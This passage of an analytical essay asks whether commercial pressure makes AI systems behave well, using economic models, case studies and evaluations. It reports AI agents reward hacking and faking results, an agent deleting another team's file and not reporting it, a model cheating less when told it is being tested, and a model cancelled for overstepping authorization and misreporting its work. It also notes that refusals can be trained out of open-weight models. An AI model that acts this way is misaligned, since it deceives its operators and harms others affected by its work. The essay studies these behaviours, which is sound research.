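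Because the operator pays a deposit before entering, no one has to find the operator later. In *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*, Cohen, whose company has spent a lot of engineering time on false reports, proposes a deposit of about $100 per report, with generous refunds for honest mistakes. Cantina's *Deposits for Bounty Submissions* describes a working version at a company that hosts bug bounties. A sender gets the deposit back for a valid report or an honest mistake, and loses it for spam, a clearly AI-generated report or a deliberately exaggerated one. Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, instead makes senders destroy a small amount of its currency, with no refunds.

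A deposit can encourage senders to be careful, because careful senders get their money back. In the earlier curl example, testing became worthwhile when each false report cost the sender about $32. A program with a $100 deposit would therefore have to keep it for about a third of false reports to make testing worthwhile. Cantina's rule against AI-generated reports is less useful, because it penalizes senders for using AI as well as for making errors. Someone who uses AI to find a real flaw would have a reason to hide that use, as senders did at curl when asked to disclose it.

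Cohen concedes that scammers could set up fake bounty programs, collect the payments and reject every report. They would then profit from rejecting valid reports, much as an insurer can profit from wrongly refusing care.

Spam earns so little per message that a tiny charge could stop much of it. A thousandth of a cent per email would have exceeded what the Storm pharmacy campaign earned. But Storm sent its emails from hijacked computers, so the owners of those computers might have had to pay.

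### Ending a reward

Taking away a reward can discourage careless activity, but it gives the people who remain no new reason to check their work.

Curl's experience suggests that this can be enough. In March 2026, when better reports began to replace slop at curl, submissions to Bugcrowd, a large bug bounty platform, more than quadrupled over three weeks. Most were false or low-quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Senders could use the same AI models in both places, so the difference is some evidence that ending the rewards drove careless senders away from curl. But money is not the only motive. In *Open source security in spite of AI*, Brockmeier (2026) writes that someone from a project that had never paid rewards told Stenberg its reports had risen by 600 percent.

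Medicare could apply the same idea to its pilot by paying the screening companies a flat fee instead of a share of the savings, so that they no longer earn more by refusing needed care. An insurer's incentive to refuse care is harder to remove, because the insurer keeps the money it does not spend.

### A right to contest

An appeal can correct one decision without making the next one any less likely to be wrong. Raji and colleagues describe how the Educational Testing Service, using voice recognition to look for cheating on English tests in Britain, classified 58 percent of 58,459 tests as invalid. The Home Office began canceling visas although it lacked the expertise to check the results. About 12,500 people appealed their immigration decisions and 3,600 won, only a fraction of them by disproving the accusation. In Idaho, officials who reviewed appeals against an algorithm that set disability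 benefits felt they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question its results.

Appeals improve later decisions only if reviewers can overrule the software and the operator loses something when they do. A penalty for each reversal would give Medicare Advantage insurers such a loss, but it could also lead them to fight appeals they now concede.

In policing, an arrest gives people a better chance to contest an error than a threat does. Vagle's *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* describes how Angela Lipps spent more than five months in jail after face recognition linked her to a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. A judge dismissed the charges, and the police chief in West Fargo said his department had changed its AI policies. When an agent threatens to put an observer on a watchlist, there are no charges for a judge to dismiss,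 and she has to sue to find out whether she is on one. The Maine plaintiffs sued and asked the court to order the deletion of records on people observing immigration operations, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

Internal checks could catch some errors without a lawsuit. But by February 2025 the Department of Homeland Security had rescinded a directive that required bias testing and oversight of face recognition, according to an Illinois lawsuit covered in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric visual surveillance dragnet*.

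### Refusal by a supplier

A supplier can refuse service before anyone gets hurt, but some operators have no independent supplier. The Pasco sheriff's office wrote its own formula, and UnitedHealth bought the company that developed nH Predict.

In the cases that involve a supplier, the supplier has more influence if the operator cannot easily replace it. Fraudsters and the operator of the matplotlib agent could easily switch models. A spammer cannot replace Gmail, because many of his recipients read their mail there. A site funded by advertising likewise needs someone to sell its ad space. Mail providers and ad exchanges are therefore better placed than AI developers to reduce these activities, but they would have to refuse service specifically because of false claims to make the operators more honest.

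## What economic models and tests show about market pressure

The operators in the six cases had weak reasons to fix at least some of their errors, so their conduct cannot show how much market pressure improves safety when errors cost the operator money. Economists have begun to study this with mathematical models, and computer scientists have measured how AI behaves when they train it to win customers or test it on ordinary work.

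### How much safety a profit-seeking company buys

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an industry in which one developer supplies a language model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the developer and the agencies can prevent some of these accidents by paying for more safety training.

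The developer first decides how much safety training to do, and each company negotiates a fee for using the model. Each company then decides how much training to add with its own data, and finally how much to produce. A company's cost for each unit it sells is

a + b/n^β

Here n is the amount of safety training data used for the company's version of the model, b is what the company loses from accidents that more data could prevent, and a covers all its other costs. A larger β means preventable accidents fall faster as data is added. If β is one half, a company needs four times as much data to halve its preventable accidents.

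A company keeps adding data until the next piece costs as much as it saves, which happens at

n = (β × b × A/λ)^(1/(1 + β))

where λ is the price of a piece of data and A is how much the company's profit rises when its unit cost falls. If the developer's own training already reaches this level, the company adds nothing.

Tsoy finds that competing companies buy more safety training than would maximize the industry's total profit. A company with lower costs can undercut its rivals and take some of their customers, so it gains much more than the industry as a whole does. For example, with six companies, fairly similar products (0.75 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β set to 1, the formulas imply twice as much safety data as would maximize industry profit. That amount is also 9 percent more than would maximize "market welfare," which adds customers' gains to profits.

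Market welfare leaves out the harm that accidents do to customers, and it leaves out people who are not customers entirely, so this result supports the commercial argument less than it seems to. Companies that invest too much by this measure may still invest too little for the people their accidents hurt. Adding competitors does not make each company safer either. In the same example, going from two companies to six reduces the safety data behind each company's model by about a quarter, because each company sells less and so gains less from lower costs.

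The developer, however, may invest too little in training. Tsoy assumes that nobody blames or sues the developer for accidents, so the developer gains from a safer model only through higher fees. Its training helps every company at once, but each company bargains separately and keeps part of the benefit. If the companies pay a flat subscription, the developer captures half of each company's gain, and doubling the value of training to them takes four times as much data, then the developer does a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry. The companies would profit by jointly paying for more, but they don't because they negotiate separately.

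If the companies make up the shortfall themselves, their products end up equally safe, but the industry spends more because each company repeats work the developer could have done once for everyone. The shortfall makes products less safe only when the companies add no training of their own.

### When accidents cost the operator nothing

Tsoy does not study operators who lose nothing from accidents, but the formula can be applied to them by setting b to zero. This is consistent with Tsoy's approximations, which already assume that b is small. The operator's cost per unit is then a, however much data it adds, so safety training saves it nothing and its best choice is to buy none. If all of a developer's customers are like this, the developer has no reason to invest either, since none of them would pay more for a safer model. These conclusions come from applying the model and are not findings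 of the paper.

The table uses invented figures to show what happens as b shrinks. Suppose that a company with a single batch of safety data would lose $1 million to preventable accidents, each batch costs $100, β is 1, and the developer does no extra training.

| Share of the accident cost that falls on the company | Batches it buys | Spending on safety data | Preventable accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
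| All of it | 100 | $10,000 | Baseline |
| A quarter | 50 | $5,000 | Twice as many |
| 1 percent | 10 | $1,000 | Ten times as many |
| None | 0 | $0 | As many as the developer's model causes |

Spending falls gradually here because a company can buy less training instead of none, whereas in the simple condition for a fix an operator either pays or doesn't. Competition affects A, which the formula multiplies by b, so when b is zero the result is zero in any market, however strong the competition.

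Tsoy gives every company the same b, but in practice one developer's customers differ. For an insurer that profits from wrongful refusals, b would be negative. A bank's fees may also pay for safety training that affects the model a spammer uses.

Fines raise b, so they work through the company's own incentives. A minimum safety standard could affect even a company whose b is zero. In Tsoy's model, neither approach reduces safety investment, though strict standards cut profits and may lead companies to stop using AI. An earlier model by Laufer and colleagues found that weak safety standards could backfire, so the result depends on how one models the industry. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, which is unrealistic for fraudsters, and leaves out catastrophic risks.

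### Prices and agents that waste computing power

The companies in Tsoy's model decide how safe their AI will be, but Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, considers companies that cannot fully control it. Pinter is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks.

In this model, companies hand computing power to an AI agent that pursues two things. One is the company's profit. The other is a score that the owner does not value, such as passing a performance test without building the software the test was meant to check. The owner knows about this second goal but cannot dictate how the agent uses the computing power. The agent diverts some of it to the score until

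m × P = s

Here P is the extra profit from one more unit of useful computing, m is the share of profit that people expect to keep after any shared disaster, and s is the extra score from diverting that unit instead.

Prices restrain the agent by raising P. When agents divert a lot of computing power, less is left for production, so companies want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labor makes the remaining useful computing more profitable, so the agent gives up more profit if it diverts another unit. With the values in Pinter's main example, diverting half of the computing power reduces output and wages by 13 percent and raises P by 74 percent. Even if wages were fixed, P would rise by 59 percent because useful computing would be scarcer.

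Shared risk has the opposite effect. Pinter assumes that each diversion raises the chance of a disaster that destroys part of everyone's output. This risk lowers m, because people expect to keep less of their profits, but it doesn't lower the agent's score. Useful work therefore becomes less attractive to the agent, so the agent diverts more, which raises the risk further. The agent would not divert more if the risk lowered its score as much as it lowered profits.

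The two forces can balance at more than one level. In an illustration where the disaster destroys 99 percent of output, the economy can settle with agents diverting about 3 percent of computing power or about 87 percent. The chance of disaster is roughly 14 percent in the first case and 99 percent in the second. The agents' goals and the technology are the same in both cases, but the agents' expectations differ. Useful work is worthwhile when agents expect little diversion, because profits look safe, but they have little profit left to protect if they expect a great deal of it.

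Pinter also finds that companies may build too much AI capacity, because each ignores the risk it adds for the others. This result reverses in an example with two industries, so the model does not give a general case for cutting investment. When every company pays to check agents more closely, agents do more useful work, wages rise, and useful computing becomes less profitable, which undoes part of the benefit. Moving some money from capacity to checking can still make people better off.

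Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values to get a sense of which outcome is likely. Their central estimates imply a single outcome with little diversion. These estimates are guesses about an invented economy, and Pinter presents the exercise as exploratory, so they provide little evidence about actual agents.

This discipline depends on an owner who wants useful output. The model counts diverted computing as a loss to the owner, so it deals with agents that are misaligned with their operator. The AutoBait group produced shocking articles that nobody checked. An agent that cared about the group's profit would have had a reason to keep writing them, and higher ad prices would have strengthened that reason. The operator of the matplotlib agent had no revenue. In Pinter's terms, P was zero, so an agent working for that operator would have given up no profit by doing something else.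 Pinter does not discuss such operators.

### Errors that cost more to find than to ignore

Pinter's owners would like to stop the diversion but can't do so directly. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) describe companies that could check their AI's work but choose not to. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of what people can.) They start from the premise that the cost of having AI do a task falls quickly because computing keeps getting cheaper. The cost of checking the result falls much more slowly, because checking takes experienced people's time and some mistakes take years to show.

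As with a fix, a company will skip a check that costs more than the company itself expects to lose from a failure. Catalini and colleagues predict that this will happen more often over time, as tasks get longer and checking them costs more. Suppose a company loses $30 on average from an unchecked task. It will pay $10 to have someone look over a short piece of code, but not $50 to have someone examine a week of an agent's work. A company can therefore become an indifferent operator as tasks get longer, even though each error costs it as much as before.

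Catalini and colleagues express the resulting volume of bad work as

(1 − τ) × (1 − v) × L

where L is the amount of work that agents do, v is the share people can check, and τ is how closely the agents' work matches what people intended. If agents do a million tasks, people check 400,000, and 5 percent of the rest miss their purpose, 30,000 bad results go unnoticed. If agents then do twice as much work and people still check 400,000 tasks, the number is 80,000.

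The company saves the cost of checking, while much of the loss from bad work falls on others. The paper calls this loss a "Trojan Horse" externality because the bad work looks like good work when it arrives. Competition can make the problem worse, since a company that pays for checks has higher costs than a rival that doesn't. The paper proposes making companies liable for the failures they now pass on to others, together with public investment in ways of checking. Liability would still have the limits Shavell identified for people who cannot pay.

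The prediction assumes that checking stays expensive, which the paper probably overstates. Using AI to check AI is cheap, but Catalini and colleagues warn that the two systems may miss the same mistakes. Other checks, such as automatic tests, do not have this problem. Such tests protected curl from careless code without taking a maintainer's time.

Some of the examples also fit the argument better than others. Catalini and colleagues cite Zillow, the property company whose pricing algorithm overvalued houses it was buying in 2021. The case shows how errors can build up unnoticed, but Zillow owned the houses and took the losses itself. It is therefore better evidence that a company can miss its errors even when it has a lot to lose than that companies ignore errors when others bear the losses.

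### Training AI to win customers, votes and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether competition for an audience could itself make AI less honest. They trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts based on real product descriptions, candidates' biographies and news articles.

For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini simulated twenty people with different invented biographies, who each picked the message they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the majority's choice. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the simulated people's comments. They tested the trained model against its original version on 1,024 new items for each task and used GPT-4o to check for false or harmful content. They instructed the models to stay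 truthful throughout.

The table gives results for the second method. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55 percent of its contests with the original.

| Task and model | Gain in contests won | False messages before training | False messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
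| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False messages became more common in five of the six rows. The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where false messages nearly tripled, from about 17 to 49 of 1,024. In one example, the trained model reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article gave the toll as at least 78.

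Most of the figures in the paper's summary are relative increases, which makes them sound more dramatic. The summary also pairs some gains in sales or votes with increases in deception or disinformation from different training runs. It lists a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but Llama made that gain under the first method, which raised deception by 5.7 percent. The 14 percent rise came from the second method. GPT-4o checked those pitches three times, and in two of the checks it found the same rate of deception before and after training. For elections, the summary combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. The social media figures come from the same training run.

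Dishonesty and winning also did not always increase together. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive although they hardly won more contests. Llama won more contests on social media while its posts became more accurate. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, income and other demographic facts, populist language and deceptive sales pitches still increased. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly. The experiment is good evidence that training for approval can increase false claims, but weak evidence that it usually will.

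Real people shown pairs of Llama's sales pitches preferred the trained model's version 520 times out of 925, or 56.2 percent, almost exactly as the simulation had predicted. El and Zou did not test the election or social media results with real people.

The simulated buyers read only the two pitches, which limits what the results show about real markets. They could not compare the pitches with the product description, return a phone case that turned out not to be silicone, or leave a bad review. The seller therefore faced no penalty for a false claim, and training rewarded the claim whenever it sounded better. In a real shop some buyers would complain, and El and Zou suggest that real users might penalize invented facts. Their experiment is closer to an advertising page with no regular readers than to a company that depends on repeat customers.

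When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models on election material, OpenAI's system rejected the job. They found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media engagement.

### How often current models cheat

The models El and Zou tested in that experiment were small even at the time. Gray Swan, an AI security startup, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on December 1, 2026, and it covers many of the strongest models on the market. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which researchers call reward hacking. An agent may tamper with the system that scores it, or take a shortcut that meets the stated goal but defeats its purpose.

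*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case in which someone asked an agent to free up storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. Gray Swan used 25 scenarios in 11 software environments and ran each version five times.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
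|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX's AI division | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places among the 20 models. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. That matters because operators can use open-weight models to avoid a developer's restrictions.

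### Why the spread does not settle the argument

The table can't show whether commercial pressure reduces cheating, because every developer in it faces that pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic sell agents to businesses, which lose money when an agent fakes its work, and their agents cheat least. But Google and SpaceX also sell to paying customers, and each released a model that cheated in more than half of its runs.

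Cheating rates among Google's own models range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent. Differences in pressure between companies cannot explain that range, since the models share one company and its reputation. The models may differ in size, price, release date or training, any of which could affect the rate. OpenAI's low rates could come from customers' demands, its researchers' own concern about cheating, or fear of regulators.

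The test also mostly measures alignment with the operator. An agent that fakes a result usually cheats the person who assigned the task. That person has a reason to complain, so market pressure should work best on this kind of error. A low rate of such errors would not show that the model refuses to write fraudulent messages, or that it treats strangers well when its operator does not care about them. The deleted file is a partial exception, because the loss fell on another team.

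Models can also cheat at different rates in tests than in ordinary use. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It took a shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when an added line told it that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent. If buyers judge models by published tests, a developer could profit from a model that behaves well only when it recognizes that it is being tested. The experiment used a single environment, so it is weak evidence that this has happened, and peralice called the findings very tentative.

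Tests can also rank the same models differently. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tied in Gray Swan's test, but on a benchmark that peralice's group was developing, Opus cheated about three times as often as Fable. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses an AI monitor to read through agents' work and treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cheating.

An agent's surroundings also affect whether it cheats. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. When Vaid told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated. On a new problem, 70 percent of the agents that had seen this cheated, compared with 32 percent of those that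 had seen nothing.

An operator who accepts any result that passes could therefore get much more cheating than a published rate suggests, and the cheating could spread through a team of agents. Rejecting bad work gives limited protection. In one experiment, 34 percent of agents who saw an earlier cheat also cheated, even though an AI reviewer had rejected the one they saw. An operator who starts to care about errors may need to reject cheated work and also keep other agents from seeing it.

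To measure the effect of market pressure, researchers would need to know whether customers left developers whose agents cheated, and whether those developers' next models improved more than other developers' did. Gray Swan's tracker could make such a study easier because it gives buyers independent figures to compare, much like the crash tests Daniela Amodei had in mind, and records successive models from the same developer.

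## How far the claim about profit survives

Without such a study, the best way to judge the claim that profit pushes AI toward good behavior is to take it apart. It depends on four premises:

1. Operators lose something when their AI makes an error.
2. They notice the error.
3. They can get a fix that costs less than the errors do.
4. The fix reaches other operators who use the same model.

An operator will improve its own system only if the first three conditions hold for it. The fourth, that fixes spread widely, matters for everyone else. If it holds, the first three need to hold only for the customers a developer most wants to keep, and even careless operators get better AI.

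The premises fail in different ways across the six cases. In Pasco County the first two failed, because the sheriff's office lost almost nothing by making a pointless visit and hardly anyone could tell it who did not belong on the list. The first fails for the threats in Maine, which work whether or not the app identifies anyone correctly. It also fails for pages made for advertising, which earn as much from a false story as from a true one. The first three hold for bulk fraudsters when a mistake wastes their own time, but the harm to their victims is not an error. People who sent false reports to curl lost almost nothing by doing so, and the operator of the matplotlib agent had little to lose and says he did not read its attack before it was published. UnitedHealth can see its own reversals, so the second premise holds, but the first fails when refusing needed care saves the company money.

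The third premise mostly held. Deputies could have corrected an address, and the agent's operator could have asked to see its posts before it published them. The exception is crime prediction, if Raji and colleagues are right that nobody can do it accurately. So technology was seldom the obstacle, and making fixes cheaper will not help much unless they become almost free.

### What careful customers do for everyone else

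Defenders of the commercial argument can accept that some operators gain nothing from fixing errors and still expect those operators' AI to improve. Most spammers use the same language models as banks, hospitals and software companies rather than training their own. These other customers lose money from errors and presumably bring developers far more revenue than spammers do. A developer that trains its model to invent fewer facts for a law firm has no reason to maintain a worse version for spammers.

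Whether the developer makes the fix depends on how much of its business comes from customers who care. Suppose a fix costs $10 million and would save customers $30 million if all of them lost money from the error. If the developer can collect half of those savings, it collects $15 million and makes the fix. If a third of its business comes from operators who save nothing, it collects $10 million and only breaks even. These figures are invented, and there is no reliable estimate of the share of developers' revenue that comes from indifferent operators. It is probably well below a third, so spillover should be common for errors that most businesses dislike. The better reports to curl were probably an example.

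Improvements can spill over only between operators that share a model, however, and the Pasco sheriff's office had its own formula. UnitedHealth and Humana did share a model, nH Predict, but both save money when they refuse care, so neither had much reason to demand a version that led to fewer wrongful refusals.

The claim also requires careful customers to care about the errors that operators like AutoBait have no reason to fix. If a law firm's demand for real citations leads to a model that invents less, AutoBait gets a model that is less likely to make up a medical symptom. But businesses also pay for obedience, and a model that followed AutoBait's request for shocking claims more closely would probably have made the group's pages worse.

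Operators who bring AI developers little revenue can still do a lot of harm. A thousand of AutoBait's longest articles would have brought its AI suppliers at most $2,240. A developer would hardly notice losing that customer, but it would also earn almost nothing by studying how the customer affects readers.

An operator who doesn't mind errors can save money by choosing a cheaper model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British institute AISI, compares the cost of two models on cybersecurity tasks that both solved every time. At advertised prices, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, cost 28 cents. If the more expensive model made two fewer errors per 100 tasks on other work of this size, the extra $12.22 per task would be worth paying only for an operator who loses more than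 $611 from each error, as a bank might but a spammer would not.

Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open-weight models will take a growing share of repetitive automated work. Most of that work is legitimate, but it also includes bulk messages and machine-written pages. If the prediction is right, careless operators may increasingly use models whose developers are not under pressure from the most demanding customers.

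### How quickly ability reaches open-weight models

An operator who switches to an open-weight model does not fall far behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the first day that a publicly available closed model had matched each major open-weight model's score on an index of ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 the gap had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Developers may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, but customers could not have bought those.

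Other measurements give similar results. In *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag at four months for the first part of 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the group found a longer lag for cybersecurity in October, of six to seven months. In July, AISI had measured four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so the October figure does not mean the gap widened again.

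Some of this ability may come directly from closed models through *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested Z.ai, another Chinese company, had built its GLM-5.2 model partly by distilling models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and the suggestion is unproven. If it is true, the money that banks and hospitals spend on closed models has helped improve a model that anyone can download.

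The fourth premise therefore holds well for ability, with a delay of a few months, but less clearly for honest work. Several open-weight models did badly on Gray Swan's test of cheating, even though paying customers want agents that don't cheat. One test is weak evidence, but the difference would make sense, because a developer can advertise a high ability score, while customers may take months to discover that an agent fakes some of its work.

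### Why restraint is easier to remove

Developers restrain a model by training it to decline harmful requests, and by monitoring how customers use it, blocking suspicious requests and closing accounts. AISI points out that the second method requires control over access, which a developer gives up when it publishes the weights. The trained refusals remain in the published model, but anyone who has the weights can train it further, which AISI says can often reverse the refusals easily.

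An operator could also train accuracy out of a model, but almost nobody would want to. Even a fraudster prefers a model that remembers what his target told it. Accuracy survives in open-weight models because their operators value it or at least do not mind it, while restraint lasts only until it gets in the way of someone who knows how to remove it. According to the commercial argument, accuracy and restraint spread together as good behavior, but they do so only through models that the developer still controls.

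Evaluators disagree somewhat about how strong the safeguards on leading open-weight models are at release. CAISI, a US government center that tests AI models, called GLM-5.2's safeguards "mixed" because they blocked some dangerous requests and allowed others. The nonprofit SaferAI found that the same model refused none of its risky tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Both could be right if they tested different requests. Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, was harsher about the next version, GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) say in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai released it without meaningful safeguards. Anthropic gains if buyers believe this, but AISI, which has nothing to sell, also reported that safeguards had barely impeded its own tests of recent open-weight models.

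These tests mostly concern hacking and biology, where refusals are supposed to be firmest. They say little about spam or romance fraud.

Publishing the weights also makes a model permanent. AISI counts this among the benefits, because a hospital or research group can rely on a model that its supplier cannot change or withdraw. Permanence is just as useful to an operator who profits from errors. A developer that fixes a closed model can retire the old version, but it cannot retire copies on other people's computers.

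How much this matters depends on the operator. An indifferent operator has little reason to modify a model, because its restraint seldom gets in his way. The operator of the matplotlib agent apparently did not try to get around its models' safeguards, and stronger restraint in those models might have prevented the attack on Shambaugh. Spillover of restraint can therefore still protect people from careless operators. But a fraudster runs into refusals regularly and gains by removing them, so spillover works less well against many of the people third parties most need protection from.

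### Pressure on the developers themselves

A developer may also hold back a model when no customer has complained. In September 2026 OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex the next month, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) says the model was supposed to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. That ability is valuable, so the company probably gave up a good deal of money, at least for a while.

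Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, gave two reasons for the cancellation: the model did worse than its predecessor at staying within what it was authorized to do, and at reporting what it had done. Both faults would hurt the customer who assigned the work. The cancellation therefore supports the commercial argument for alignment with the operator and suggests that a developer will sometimes act before customers find a problem. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test. But none of this shows how OpenAI would treat a fault that harmed only third parties.

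Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed the model's release in August because it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities. The company also expanded its safety tests and paused some internal work. In the spring, Anthropic had limited Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders for similar reasons, to let them find and fix weaknesses first. Most of the people these decisions protected were not customers. Fear of regulation or bad publicity may have contributed, along with the companies' own concern, but both companies accepted delays or limits on their releases to avoid harming third parties.

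The protection lasted only a few months. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, and by then Fasano and colleagues considered GLM-5.3 comparable to Mythos Preview at attacking software. They say defenders had used the time to find more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software, so a delay can help a lot when there is something to fix. It helps less against romance fraud, because potential victims have no equivalent of a software update to install.

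Reputation, lawsuits and account bans also put pressure on developers and operators, but they do little about fraud, because victims seldom know which model was involved and a banned operator can switch to another model. Reputation and lawsuits work better when, for example, a grieving family knows which chatbot a relative used.

Some people expect AI to behave well because of public alarm more than pressure from customers. They argue that as AI becomes more powerful, journalists, employees, voters and governments will make it nearly impossible to release a model that might cause a catastrophe, so a company that wants to sell such a model will have to solve alignment first. This may well be true of dangers that most people recognize and fear. But nobody is likely to halt a release because the model will make spam cheaper or might help an insurer refuse claims faster.

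### When governments buy AI to prevent protest

Pasco County's list suggests that an operator who wants to frighten people doesn't need accuracy, but a study of China suggests that such operators may pay for it anyway. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined news records of local unrest with government contracts for face recognition, registrations of new software and reports of software exports to examine whether unrest leads police to buy AI, whether the AI prevents later unrest, and what happens to the companies that sell it.

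Local police bought more face recognition in the quarter after an episode of unrest. Richer or faster-growing places might have had both more unrest and more AI, so the economists also used the weather, which affects whether people protest but should not otherwise change what the police buy. The results were similar. To test whether the AI worked, they looked at weather that tends to bring unrest. It had a smaller effect where the police already had more AI. AI that other parts of government had bought made no such difference.

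The sellers also benefited. Two years after its first contract with police in an area of recent unrest, a company was producing about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 percent, and some of these were for commercial customers. Companies also became three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues found that these police contracts led to more new software than contracts with other government offices in the same areas, so the gains did not come only from connections in local government.

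A defender of the commercial argument could say that even a police force trying to suppress protest is a demanding customer, and that its spending improves products for everyone. The economics of deterrence gives some reason to expect such a force to demand accuracy, since a government that wants obedience needs to punish the right people. The police in the study also bought more high-resolution cameras, which give the software better images. Beraja and colleagues take this as evidence that officials wanted the technology to work and were not buying it for show.

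The study measured how much software companies produced, not how often that software misidentified people. A company can release ten more products without making any of them more accurate. Less unrest doesn't establish accuracy either, because people who see new cameras may stay home whether or not the software can recognize them.

Even if the software did become more accurate, only some third parties would benefit. Passersby would be less likely to be mistaken for protesters and arrested, but protesters would be easier to find. The software would be better aligned with its operator, and any pressure toward that kind of alignment can make an AI system more dangerous to the people its operator wants to control. The commercial argument is right that coercive governments can be good customers, but when such a customer knows exactly whom it wants to intimidate, better software does not make those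 people safer.

The study also shows that police spending on political control helped companies make commercial products, so a shop may get better software because a government was worried about protests. Defenders of the claim about profit usually have spillover in the opposite direction in mind.

### Whether companies will get even what they want

The AI safety researchers Andrew Critch and Paul Christiano disagreed in a 2021 online exchange about what commerce would achieve. Critch expects companies to make their AI do what they want because they have a strong financial reason to. He worries about what happens when many such systems, each serving its own company, compete.

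He illustrated this with a story in which companies hand over more and more management to AI and trade mostly with other automated companies. At first each board meets regularly with its automated chief executive to keep it on course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to carry on without meeting. The AI warns that it will then follow the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead because rivals are doing the same. Every board would prefer that all the companies slow down, but they fail to reach an agreement. Eventually the companies use up land, water and air that people need to survive.

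Christiano thought the story described AI that was misaligned with its owners in the ordinary way. He asked why an automated chief executive that served its board would not explain where things were heading and help arrange an agreement. He also doubted that looking after people would cost a company enough to put it out of business. Critch answered that the cost might be small in the long run but large during an early race, when a company that ignored human values could pull ahead quickly.

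Part of their disagreement was about what "aligned" means. Critch objected to treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks, because small failures add up. A system that makes the right decision 99.99 percent of the time has about a 37 percent chance of making 10,000 decisions without a mistake, and almost no chance of making a million without one. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and ignores whether anyone corrects them. But it explains why a board that is happy with each decision could still dislike their combined result.

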